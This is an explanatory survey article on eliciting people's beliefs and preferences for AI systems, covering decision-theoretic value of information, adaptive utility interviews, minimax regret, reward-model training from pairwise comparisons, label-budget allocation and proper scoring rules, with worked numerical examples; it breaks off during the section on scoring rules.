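# Extracting human beliefs and preferences for AI: accuracy, cost and the need for direct human intervention

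## What is being extracted, and what do accuracy and cost mean?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail for someone else to act on it. A doctor does it when she asks a patient how he feels about the risks of an operation. Computer scientists took up the subject because programs now make choices on people's behalf. They recommend articles, advise on medical tests and, in the case of language models, write answers to almost any request. The right answer often depends on the user, so the program can't look it up, and getting it from the user takes time, attention and money. Broadly, elicitation is any procedure that obtains a person's beliefs or preferences in a form a system can use, from a long interview to a log of clicks. Researchers in the field study how accurately a given amount of human effort can capture a person's beliefs and preferences, and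 how much of that effort can be replaced by methods that take less time, attention or money.

### Beliefs and preferences

A belief is something a person takes to be true, usually with some degree of confidence. A preference is a ranking: she would rather have this outcome than that one. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, keeps the two apart and then combines them. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, writes the expected utility of a decision d as

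EU(d, u) = Σ Pr_d(s) × u(s)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes s. Pr_d(s) is the probability of outcome s after decision d, and u(s) measures how much the user values that outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probabilities represent the beliefs behind the choice, and the utilities represent the preferences.

John Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives a simple example of a person asking for something that would not serve his aim. Ron has pneumonia, and drug A is the best treatment, but he asks for drug B because he mistakenly thinks it is better. B would do almost nothing for him. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Ron values recovery at 1 and continued illness at 0. Drug A cures 90% of patients and B cures 10%, but Ron has the two figures reversed. He therefore thinks B has an expected utility of 0.9, when it is actually 0.1. A system that records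 only "Ron prefers B" will give him the worse drug, even though he asked for B because he wanted to recover.

A system cannot detect the mistake from the request alone, because a patient who knew the medical facts and wanted to stay ill would also ask for B. To tell the two patients apart, it needs evidence about what each believes as well as what each wants. Beliefs can also be worth extracting for their own sake, since Ron may know things that are not in any database, such as where it hurts or whether he is likely to finish a course of tablets.

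Beliefs and preferences are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Harsanyi argues that a reasoned preference always rests on factual assumptions. Someone prefers one concert to another because she expects better music there, and perhaps a chance to meet friends. If the friends are going elsewhere, her preference may change. Preferences about means, such as a drug or a concert, therefore tend to depend more on beliefs than preferences about ends do. But a means can also become an end. Harsanyi's example is an engineering student who takes up mathematics as a tool and comes to enjoy it. A system that still treated mathematics as only a means to engineering would then misrepresent his preferences.

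### Three answers from one person

Writers usually distinguish three kinds of preference. Stated preferences are what people say they want. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers from people's choices. Idealised preferences are what people would want with full information and sound reasoning; Harsanyi calls these "informed preferences".

A person's revealed, stated and idealised preferences can all differ. Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who decides after much thought that he should quit but still lights up whenever the urge comes, so his behaviour conflicts with his considered judgment. Suppose instead that Jack smokes twenty cigarettes a day and tells a health app that he wants to get down to five, a number he picks only because he thinks five a day does no harm. If he knew the medical facts, he would want to stop altogether. His revealed preference is twenty, his stated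 preference is five and his idealised preference is none.

Suppose the app predicts "five". This matches what Jack says, but not what he does or what he would want if he knew better. We can't say whether the prediction is accurate until we specify the accuracy target, which is the answer against which an elicited belief or preference is judged.

Stated answers divide further into quick judgments, made in seconds without research or discussion, and careful judgments, made after extended thought, research or discussion. Even quick answers from the same person can conflict. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people which email addresses a program should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu when shown it. Both answers seem sincere, but a system trained on the rule would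 have rejected an address the participant accepted.

For beliefs, accuracy can mean that a record matches what a person believes or that the belief itself is true. If Ron wrongly believes that B is the best drug for his pneumonia, a system that records his belief describes Ron accurately, but the belief is still false. The record is useful for predicting what Ron will do, but anyone treating him needs the medical facts, and needs to know his belief mainly to correct it.

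A system could aim to extract the preferences revealed by people's existing behaviour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, grants that data on revealed preferences are accessible and that welfare economists have studied these preferences well, but he doubts that they deserve any authority over what a system should do. They give reliable information only about choices that people actually face. People also adapt their wants to their circumstances, so data about their choices can reflect entrenched discrimination.

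Context also makes behaviour harder to interpret. Slides for a Stanford course, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, describe two academics who review conference papers. One is a senior professor with a light teaching load who writes 800 words per review. The other is a postdoc who works sixty-hour weeks, reviews at midnight and writes 400. The professor looks more thorough, but the word counts partly measure free time.

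Some people may not have a settled preference to find. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Julia Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. This does not show that these participants wanted nothing in particular, but a method that assumes people choose consistently may be wrong about a large share of them.

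Idealised preferences avoid Ron's error and Jack's weakness of will, and they are probably the most attractive thing to serve. They are also the hardest to check. Harsanyi concedes that they are theoretical constructs which nobody can observe directly. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* adds that there may be several ways to idealise the same person, with different results. It gives the example of a country-music fan whose idealised preference is for opera, although listening to opera makes him miserable. Either the idealisation went wrong or it produced a result that the actual man has good reason to reject, and it is unclear how an outsider could tell which. The same difficulty faces "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to have advanced AI act on idealised human wishes. Careful judgments are a compromise. They fall short of the ideal, but researchers can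 collect them and compare predictions with them.

Decision researchers faced this checking problem long before language models. An early report, *Learning and recovering value functions*, proposes teaching people a set of values on a matter where they have none, then eliciting those values to see whether the procedure recovers them. This is possible because values are partly learned, through instruction or feedback on results. The method gives experimenters a known right answer, which is rare in this area. But values taught in a laboratory may be much easier to recover than a patient's feelings about miscarriage.

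### What an answer costs

Elicitation cost has four parts, which can vary separately: the time a person spends answering, how taxing answering is, how long the decision has to wait, and the money spent on annotators, interviewers and software. The wait can be far longer than the answering time. For example, six experts may each need ten minutes to answer but take three weeks to reply.

Medical decisions can require a patient to answer a great many questions. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) considers advice about prenatal testing, where the best choice of test depends on how a woman regards outcomes such as a miscarriage caused by the test. More than 70 outcomes remained after impossible and very rare combinations were removed, and the usual method needs a series of questions about each. At six questions per outcome and thirty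 seconds per question (both figures are guesses, for scale), the interview would last three and a half hours. Few patients would sit through that, and those who did would be tired well before the end, so beyond some point extra questions may well make the answers worse.

Delay is a separate concern in the same example. One of the two tests can be done earlier in pregnancy than the other, and a slow consultation could rule out the earlier test before the woman has said what she thinks of it.

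Clinicians have often saved interview time by not asking patients about their preferences. Chajewska and colleagues describe the practice of applying one "universal" utility function to every patient, which led to a uniform recommendation of prenatal testing for all women above 35. Their analysis found that the best course depended considerably on the individual woman's attitudes to risk, so the uniform recommendation served women poorly if the universal function did not fit them.

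Some of these costs are easy to measure. Li and colleagues gave each participant five minutes with their system and paid about $12 an hour, or roughly a dollar a session. They measured effort by asking participants to rate how mentally demanding the exercise was, from 1 to 7. Other costs are hard to express in money. A company can pay annotators to work another thousand hours, but if the preferences that count are those of one pregnant woman, it can't add hours to her day.

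Boutilier combines several of these burdens into a single number c(q), the cost of asking question q, which can include mental load on the user, time and computation. A question is worth asking if its value of information, the expected improvement in the decision from learning the answer first, exceeds c(q).

### Accuracy and cost in one formula

Li and colleagues put the whole trade-off into one expression. An elicitation method should make the following as small as possible, on average over users:

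𝔼 [ α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s)) ]

The symbols are easiest to follow with the email task in mind.

- f stands for the person's preferences, written as a function. An email address x goes in, and the person's verdict on it comes out.
- s is the specification, meaning everything the person has supplied: a written rule, a set of labelled examples or the transcript of an interview.
- f̂(s), read "f-hat of s", is the model's imitation of f after it has learned from s.
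- C(s) is the cost of producing s. Li and colleagues suggest the number of words the user typed as one possible measure.
- A(f, f̂(s)) is the average gap between the person's verdicts and the model's, over many addresses.
- α and β are weights that set how much a unit of cost matters against a unit of error.
- 𝔼 is an average, taken over the people who might use the system and over the different specifications that each might end up giving.

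The quantity A measures disagreement between the two predictors. Li and colleagues define it as 𝔼ₓ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖, the average distance between the two, so a perfect imitation scores 0. They also call A a measure of "alignment" and describe it in words as the extent to which the model's choices agree with the human's. They must mean the distance, because A is to be minimised, and minimising agreement would select the worst model.

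The choice of weights can change which method is better. Suppose a user can either write a 40-word rule, after which the model errs on 30% of addresses, or answer an interview that takes 120 words and reduces the errors to 15%. If β is 1 and α is 0.001 per word, the rule scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 and the interview scores 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.27, so the interview is better because its score is lower. If α is three times as high, the scores become 0.42 and 0.51, and the rule is better. Li and colleagues avoid choosing α and β in their experiments by holding the cost constant and comparing accuracy, but somebody who deploys such a system has to make that choice.

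The formula also leaves open what f is. In the experiments, f was the answers participants gave on test cases soon after their five-minute session, which are quick judgments. The same mathematics would work for careful or idealised judgments if anyone could supply them. The average gap counts every error alike, whether or not it affects the decision. Boutilier instead measures the quality of the resulting decision. By that measure, a wrong guess about an outcome that cannot happen does no harm, because it never changes the choice, but a single error about an outcome that determines the best choice can ruin the decision.

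### From decision analysis to reward models

The older methods come from decision analysis, the applied branch of decision theory. Its classic tool is the standard gamble, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern in the 1940s. An interviewer asks a patient to imagine having a health condition, then asks whether she would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise kills her painlessly. The interviewer varies p until she is indifferent between taking the pill and living with the condition. If that happens at p = 0.8, life with the condition has a utility of 0.8, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. But Chajewska and colleagues note that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, and that even the order in which the interviewer tries values of p affects the result.

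Later researchers tried to ask fewer such questions. *Utility extraction*, a wiki entry from the AI alignment community, defines the term as the semi-automatic acquisition of a decision maker's preferences and sorts the research into three strands. One uses databases of utility functions collected from earlier people. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) treat a new person's utility for an outcome as unknown and estimate its probability distribution from a database of partly elicited utilities, so the interview starts from an informed guess. Another strand uses value of information to refine the guess. The program asks the question that is expected to improve the decision most, and stops when the expected loss from stopping is small enough.

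The remaining strand uses observed behaviour, without asking people any questions. It requires people to act consistently on their preferences, which Jack does not. The wiki entry credits Nielsen and Jensen with the first algorithms to allow for inconsistent behaviour, which they treat as random deviation from a "true" underlying utility function. Jack's behaviour with cigarettes fits that description badly because he deviates in the same direction every time.

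Engineers train most current language models to behave well with a later approach, learning from human feedback. In early work, people watched two short clips of a program playing a video game and picked the better one. For a chat assistant, they compare two responses to the same request. Each recorded pick is a human label. Engineers use many thousands of labels to train a reward model, which takes a response and produces a number r that predicts how much the people who made the picks would like it. They then train the assistant to produce responses with high r. People are much better at choosing between two answers than at writing down what makes an answer good, and the trained reward model can score any number of new responses without more human work.

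The link between picks and numbers is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the exponent is −1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, so the predicted probability of a person choosing a over b is about 73%. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. During training, software compares these probabilities with people's actual choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices more probable. If a person chose b in this example, r(b) would rise and r(a) would fall. The scores would change more than if she had chosen a, because b had the lower predicted probability.

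The formula gives each response one score, regardless of the other options. This relies on an assumption described in the Stanford slides, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds of choosing a over b stay the same when a third option appears. Real reviewers violate this assumption, since a decent paper looks mediocre next to an exceptional one, and reviewers have less patience for a marginal paper when they are tired. The 73% is also ambiguous. It could describe one person who wavers, or a hundred people of whom 73 firmly prefer a and 27 firmly prefer b. A reward model trained on the pooled choices gives both cases the same score, although in the second case that score reflects only the majority's preference and not that of the other 27 people.

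## Which questions are worth a person's time?

A question is worth asking if the value of the information it would provide exceeds the value of the time needed to answer it. Applying this rule requires estimating the value of an answer before anyone has given it. Decision analysts do this by comparing the choice a system would make now with the choices it would make after each possible answer.

### Putting a number on an answer

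Suppose a system has to choose a decision d for a user whose preferences it knows only roughly. If it asks nothing, it should take the decision with the highest expected utility, which is worth max EU(d). If it asks a question and receives the answer r, it can revise its estimate of her preferences and take whichever decision is then best, worth max EU(d | r). It can't tell beforehand which answer she will give, so it averages over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. The value of information is the improvement:

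VOI = Σ Pr(r) × max EU(d | r) − max EU(d)

The result is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. It is zero when no answer would change the decision.

Suppose a program must book one of two hotels for a user, where hotel A is lively, hotel B is quiet, and all the numbers are invented. With probability 0.7, the user enjoys lively places and values A at 10 and B at 4. Otherwise, she hates noise and values A at 0 and B at 8. If the program doesn't ask her, A has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and B has an expected value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2, so it should book A.

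Now suppose she can give a careful answer that is always right. She gets A when she would enjoy it and B when she wouldn't, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The value of the careful answer is 9.4 − 7 = 2.4.

A quick answer is right only 80% of the time. If she likes lively hotels, she gets A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, for an average value of 8.8. If she hates noise, she gets B with probability 0.8 and A otherwise, for an average value of 6.4. The average over both cases is 0.7 × 8.8 + 0.3 × 6.4 = 8.08, so the quick answer adds 1.08.

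Suppose the careful answer takes 2.0 units of time and trouble and the quick one takes 0.3, measured in the same units as the hotel values. In the last column, she stays ten times as long, so every hotel value is ten times as large, but the answers take the same time and trouble.

| Answer | Value | Cost | Net gain | Net gain at ten times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.40 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 22.0 |
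| Quick | 1.08 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 10.5 |

The quick answer is better for the short stay, but the careful answer becomes better once the stakes are about 1.3 times the original, and it is much better for the long stay. A modest error in judging how much a decision matters can therefore lead someone to ask the wrong kind of question.

With these numbers, a quick answer is worth having only if it is right more than about 64% of the time. Below that, the program should book the lively hotel even when she says "quiet", so asking wastes her time even if her answer is more accurate than chance.

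The program could also ask for a quick answer first, and then ask for a careful one only if she says "quiet". If she says "lively", there is only a 10% chance that she is mistaken, and a careful answer would add 0.77, less than its cost. If she says "quiet", the chance of a mistake is 37%, because most users like lively hotels, and a careful answer would add 2.21, slightly more than its cost. The net gain from this approach is 0.86, more than from either question alone.

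### Interviews that adapt to the answers

In 2000, Chajewska, Koller and Parr built an interview program around this calculation for the prenatal-testing decision. The program starts with a distribution of utilities estimated from earlier patients. It asks the most valuable question, rules out the utilities that conflict with the answer, and repeats these steps until the expected loss from stopping is below a set threshold. To estimate that loss, it draws many utility functions from its current distribution, works out the best course of testing for each, and averages how far the current recommendation falls short of that best course.

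Each question is a standard gamble at a single probability s, and if a patient turns the gamble down, her utility for the outcome is above s. The program usually asks about another outcome next rather than varying s until she is indifferent, because choosing a test doesn't require her exact utilities. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable s to ask about always lies at a point where two courses of action are equally good, so the program has only a short list of values to check.

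They tested the program on utility functions that 51 pregnant women had given for an earlier study, using four-fifths of them to build the distribution and the rest to stand in for new patients. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, which is very few for a model with 108 outcomes. Its recommendations fell short of the best by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best). The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average and cut the average shortfall to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some individual shortfalls were much larger than average, and the largest under the looser threshold was 0.28.

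The method assumes that new patients resemble earlier ones, and it had data from only 51 women. It also treats every answer as true. The reported tests treat a woman's utilities for different outcomes as unrelated, although her feelings about one outcome involving a miscarriage are surely related to her feelings about another. Finally, the program calculates each question's value as if no others would follow.

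That last assumption can go badly wrong, as Boutilier showed in 2002 with an abstract example, retold here as a menu. Six dishes are arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring dishes and dislikes the other four, but the program has no information about which two she loves. It can serve one of six mystery boxes or a safe seventh dish that she likes well enough. Each box holds one of two neighbouring dishes, with equal chances. At the midpoints of Boutilier's ranges, a loved dish is worth 0.95, a disliked one 0.05 and the safe dish 0.75.

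Suppose the program asks whether she loves dish 6. If she does, the other loved dish is either 5 or 1, and the best box is worth 0.725. If she doesn't, four pairs remain possible and the best box is worth 0.5. The safe dish is better in both cases, so the question has no value by the formula above. The same holds for every other dish, so a program that looks only one question ahead serves the safe dish without asking anything. But three truthful answers are always enough to identify the pair, and the right box is then worth 0.95. With Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question, the program would lose at most 0.06 by asking and gain 0.20.

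His remedy is to plan the whole interview as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Let P be the current distribution over the user's utilities and P_r the distribution after answer r. With costs entered as subtractions, the value of being in state P is

V(P) = max { best EU(d, P), best over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) × V(P_r) ] }

At each point the program either makes its decision or asks another question q, whichever is worth more. V appears on both sides of the equation, so the value of a question includes the value of everything the program might sensibly ask next. The factor γ slightly discounts later gains. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The user's utility function is the partially observable part, because it stays fixed and the program can infer it only from her answers.

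Boutilier's version allows for mistaken answers, which Chajewska and colleagues' does not, but the designer has to supply the error rates, and the method still needs a starting distribution. Its main drawback is that exact solutions are too hard to compute. Boutilier therefore approximated V, and he reports that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was loose. Planning ahead fixes the menu problem in principle, but a rough plan can waste a user's time in ways that a simple one-question rule would not.

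### Doing without probabilities

Both methods rely on a distribution over utilities, and for a new product or an unusual patient there may be no earlier users to estimate it from. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, use only upper and lower bounds on how much the user values each outcome. The regret of a decision is how far it falls short of the best decision for that user:

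R(d, u) = max EU(d′, u) − EU(d, u)

Here the maximum is over all available decisions d′. Because u is unknown, the system computes each decision's largest regret over all u within the bounds. It then chooses the decision for which this value is smallest, a rule called minimax regret.

In the hotel example, the program might instead know only that A is worth between 0 and 10 to the user and B between 4 and 8. If it books A, the worst case is that A is worth 0 and B is worth 8, a regret of 8. If it books B, the worst case is that A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, a regret of 6. Under the regret rule it should therefore book B, although the program with the 70% estimate booked A. The rule gives full weight to the possibility that the user hates noise, because the bounds don't include how likely that is.

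Asking her one question, whether A is worth more than 6, reduces the largest possible regret from 6 to 2. If she says yes, A is worth between 6 and 10, and booking A risks a regret of at most 8 − 6 = 2. If she says no, A is worth at most 6, and booking B risks a regret of at most 6 − 4 = 2. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how likely she is to say yes.

Choosing among questions is harder. Wang and Boutilier tried ranking them by the improvement from the less helpful answer, but this can stall the interview. Suppose the program asks whether B is worth more than 6. A yes would cut the worst loss from 6 to 4, but a no would leave it at 6, so the question scores zero. If every available question has one unhelpful answer, the interview stops with regret still high. They also tried averaging the improvement from the two answers, but then the program can pick a question at the edge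 of the current bounds, where only one answer is possible. That answer adds no information, so the program picks the same question again. The rule they found best weights each improvement by the chance of getting that answer, so it needs probabilities, which the final decision does not.

Even this rule looks only one question ahead. Wang and Boutilier accept that a sequence of questions can be worth much more than the individual questions in it, but they stay with one-step rules because planning further ahead takes too much computation.

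Minimax regret also assumes that the user's answers are correct. If A is worth 5 to her and B is worth 8, but she mistakenly says that A is worth more than 6, the program books A and calculates a maximum loss of 2 when the true loss is 3. An error does little damage when the true value is close to the boundary in the question, but if she misunderstands the question, the calculated maximum is very unreliable.

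*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) applied regret to larger problems, such as configuring a product with many options, and compared ways of choosing questions. Repeatedly halving the widest remaining range of uncertainty had the best theoretical guarantees. A cruder approach, which asks only about the utilities relevant to the currently recommended option and its strongest rival, did much better in practice.

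### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

All these methods serve one user who faces one decision. A company training a reward model, by contrast, can buy only a limited number of human labels, and the finished model will score millions of future responses. There is no single decision to improve, so researchers choose questions using substitutes for the value of information, such as the current model's uncertainty about a comparison.

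Annotators usually compare random pairs of responses, and software fits the Bradley-Terry formula to their picks to estimate the quality of each response. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested this method against seven alternatives in a simulation. They gave 100 imaginary responses hidden quality scores, generated noisy verdicts on pairs of them, and measured how closely each method's estimated scores correlated with the hidden ones.

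Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos favour Swiss InfoGain, a method that borrows from chess tournaments in which players with similar records meet. After each round it ranks possible pairs by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one response beats the other. An even contest scores 0.25 and one with a 90% favourite scores 0.09, so most comparisons are between closely matched responses. Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform Swiss InfoGain, which they describe as an 86% gain in data efficiency.

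It is less clear how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain used. The description of one experiment suggests about 550, while the other gives an average of fewer than 2,500. The 86% fits the higher figure, since 2,500 is about 14% of 17,500. The count affects another of the paper's claims, that Swiss InfoGain beat a full round-robin of all 4,950 possible pairs with a ninth of the data. If it needed close to 2,500 comparisons, it used about half the data. Its advantage over random pairs is large with either count. With more than about 15,000 comparisons, repeated round-robins did better than every other method.

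The tournament needs several rounds, because the software can't choose the next pairs until it has the answers to the last ones. Random pairs can all go out to annotators at once. If annotators take days to respond, the adaptive method needs fewer labels but takes longer than random pairing. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also rank a fixed set of responses, whereas a reward model has to score new ones. They present their method as a way to assemble better training data rather than as a replacement for the Bradley-Terry model.

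### Which kind of judgment to buy

A budget can also buy different kinds of judgment. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, give the example of content moderation. Two AI models each rate how risky a post is, at no cost. A human moderator can do a quick check and say which rating is closer to the truth, or can investigate and establish the correct rating. If a quick check costs 1 and an investigation costs ρ, the budget B has to satisfy

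ρ × (number of investigations) + (number of quick checks) ≤ B

If an investigation costs five times as much as a quick check (ρ = 5), a budget equal to the cost of 1,000 checks (B = 1,000) covers 200 investigations, 1,000 checks, or 100 investigations and 500 checks. An investigation also shows which AI rating was closer, so an investigated post doesn't also get a quick check.

The moderator has to investigate some posts to find their true ratings, because quick comparisons alone can't show how far off the models are. Suppose the two models rate a post at 3 and 5, and the moderator says that 5 is closer. The true rating could be 4.5 or it could be 10. Even thousands of these comparisons wouldn't show whether the models rate posts slightly too low or far too low. Dong and colleagues find that without a meaningful share of true labels, the final estimate need not approach the right answer,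 however many comparisons go into it. Quick comparisons are worth adding only if they supply enough information for their cost.

Like a question in the standard gamble, a quick check on ratings of 3 and 5 shows only whether the true rating is above or below 4. The check helps if the true rating could easily fall on either side of 4, but it adds no information if every plausible value is above 4.

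Dong and colleagues propose a method that starts with a small set of fully labelled items. It uses them to calculate how likely each remaining item should be to get an investigation, a quick check or nothing, choosing the probabilities that make the final estimate as precise as the budget allows. It then assigns items at random with those probabilities. They tested the method on online requests that people had scored for politeness, estimating how politeness relates to hedging words, and report clear gains over simpler ways of spending the budget.

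Dong and colleagues simulated the quick checks in that test from stored human scores instead of asking people to make them. They counted whichever AI score was nearer the human score as the preferred one, so their simulated moderator never made a mistake. They also estimated a statistic rather than training a reward model. The point about bias probably carries over to training, but the best proportions of the two kinds of judgment may not.

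### Whose answers to buy

When a training set draws on many people, researchers must also decide how many labels to collect from each person. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published this month, starts with a set of comparisons that an AI judge has already labelled by predicting what each person would choose. The judge predicts some people's choices much better than others'. The paper's method is for choosing which of these predictions to replace with a limited number of human labels.

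They measure error by the squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the person does choose that response and 0.81 if she doesn't. The real choice is unknown before anyone asks, so the method brings in three other models and takes the average of their predictions, μ, as a stand-in for the truth. If the original prediction is p, the expected error is

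s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Suppose p is 0.9 but the other models' estimate is 0.2. Then s is 0.65, so a human label looks very valuable, but the closeness score p(1 − p) is only 0.09, near the bottom of the list. If every model's estimate is 0.5, s is 0.25. Ding and colleagues' rule therefore favours confident predictions that are probably wrong, whereas Swiss InfoGain favours predictions near 0.5.

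The rule then multiplies s by two weights. The designer can use the first to prioritise a chosen group. The second is larger for people whom the training data represent less well. With the stronger setting in their experiments, a person at 75% on the accuracy scale gets about 1.6 times the weight of a person at 85%. Some weighting of this kind may be necessary, because Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly served even if the budget could have met everyone's minimum requirements.

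They compared several selection rules, each with a budget that covered 20% of the comparisons. The table gives results for their Africa collection with everyone weighted equally. The right-hand column gives the average for the 10% of people whom the labels represent worst.

| How the human labels were chosen | Average accuracy score (%) | Worst-served 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 |
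| Active preference learning | 82.9 | 78.5 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 |
| Most uncertain predictions | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| Ding and colleagues' rule | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| With every answer known in advance | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Random selection removed about a fifth of the error, as expected from replacing a fifth of the predictions. The new rule removed nearly half. Active preference learning, an earlier method that ranks comparisons by how certain the model's implied preference is, removed about 5% and did worse than random selection in all four main collections. It must have used its labels mostly on comparisons the AI judge had already predicted well.

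Looking only one question ahead does no harm here, because each label removes its own error regardless of the other labels. Repeatedly picking the best remaining comparison therefore gives the best possible set according to the estimates. This was not true of Boutilier's menu, where answers were useful only in combination.

The benefits shrink once a model learns from the labels. When the new rule chose which 20% of labels came from humans, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on only correct labels. With the established method, BAL-PM, it closed 50% to 59%. But the new rule beat BAL-PM by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, so the whole gap was probably a couple of points. Changing which people the rule favoured had even less effect on the trained model. Giving double weight to a chosen tenth of the people, together with the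 extra weight for the badly served, made that group's labels in the training data about 4 points more accurate. But in the two collections where Ding and colleagues tried four settings of the weights, no measure of the trained model's accuracy for people in the training set varied by more than 0.13 points. A designer who wants to protect a minority can't assume that buying more of its labels will make the trained model much more accurate for them.

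These "people" are also invented profiles with synthetic preferences, and a "human label" is an answer the experimenters stored in advance and then revealed. Ding and colleagues used survey questions in a separate test of selection but trained no model on them. Thirteen human raters judged a sample of the trained models' responses. On average, they ranked responses from models trained using the new selection rule above those from models trained using random selection, but they were judging what would suit a profile rather than what they wanted themselves.

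Other researchers divide the labeling between people and AI judges. *Hybrid Preferences* describes a router that predicts which mix of human and AI labels will produce the best reward model. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* describes a router that sends people the items they are likely to label differently from the AI.

### Does selection spoil the answers?

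Choosing informative questions could distort the results, for example by making an AI judge look much worse than it is. Suppose the judge labels 800 easy comparisons and 200 hard ones, and people would agree with it on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 84% overall. A researcher looking for informative cases asks people about 150 hard comparisons and 50 easy ones. They agree with the judge on 90 of the hard ones and 45 of the easy ones, so the measured rate of agreement is only 67.5%.

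The researcher can correct this distortion if they selected comparisons at random with known probabilities. Each hard comparison had a 150/200 chance of selection and each easy one a 50/800 chance. Dividing each group's agreements by its chance of selection gives 90/0.75 + 45/0.0625 = 120 + 720 = 840 out of 1,000, which is the right answer. Dong and colleagues assign items at random for this kind of reason. Swiss InfoGain and Ding and colleagues' rule take the comparisons with the highest scores, so the rest have no chance of selection and weighting can't correct for their absence.

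Ding and colleagues avoid part of the problem by keeping every comparison in the training set, with AI labels on those that nobody answered. This doesn't correct errors that all the models share. If the AI judge and the three other models all give 0.9 and the person would choose the other response, s is 0.09 and the comparison will probably never reach a human. More labels chosen by the same rule wouldn't help much. It seems worth spending a small part of the budget on randomly chosen comparisons, which would at least show how common such errors are.

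The most informative questions may also be the ones people answer worst. Chajewska and colleagues say that people make more errors in answering questions about gambles the closer they are to their point of indifference. Their program mostly avoided that region. Its first question was on average 0.41 away from the patient's indifference point on a scale from 0 to 1, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. These distances are reassuring for a short interview, but they shrink with each question, and nobody measured how often patients would have answered wrongly at each distance.

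Selection by closeness is more exposed to this problem because it picks the pairs that people find hardest to separate. If 100 annotators split 50 to 50, the closeness score is still 0.25, the highest possible, so the software would keep paying for labels on a question that is effectively settled. An even split can also come from annotators who firmly disagree, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) treats such a split as information about the population to preserve in training.

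A value-of-information calculation can account for wrong answers if it uses the right error rate. In the hotel example, lowering the accuracy of the quick answer from 80% to 65% cuts its value from 1.08 to 0.09, below its cost of 0.3. Boutilier's program uses the same error rate whether a question is near the user's indifference point or far from it, which contradicts the pattern that Chajewska and colleagues describe. They suggest assigning a higher cost to questions near indifference, and a lower cost to a second question in a row about the same outcome, because the patient already has it in mind. Setting those costs would require asking live respondents the selected questions and counting their mistakes. The three recent studies of labelling budgets used simulated or stored answers instead.

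## How can a person's beliefs be elicited truthfully?

A good question achieves little if the respondent has a reason to distort the answer or no reason to think about it. A consultant may claim more certainty than she has because clients like confidence, and an annotator paid a fixed fee per label earns more by clicking quickly. If the answer will later become known, as with tomorrow's weather, the standard remedy is to pay respondents by a formula under which they expect to earn the most by stating the probability they really hold. Economists have extended this idea, less reliably, to questions whose answers nobody will ever learn.

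### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster states a probability q that it will rain tomorrow. Let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and charge her a penalty of (x − q)², the same squared gap that Ding and colleagues used to measure error. This is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950. If she believes that the chance of rain is 70%, she can expect the following penalties:

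| She says | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Her best report is the true one. The same holds for any belief p, because

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The left side is the expected penalty. On the right, p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what she says, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p.

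*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Its version of the Brier score sums the squared errors for rain and dry weather, which doubles every figure above without changing the best report.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance between x and q, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 0.7 but only 0.30 by saying 1, so she would do better to exaggerate.

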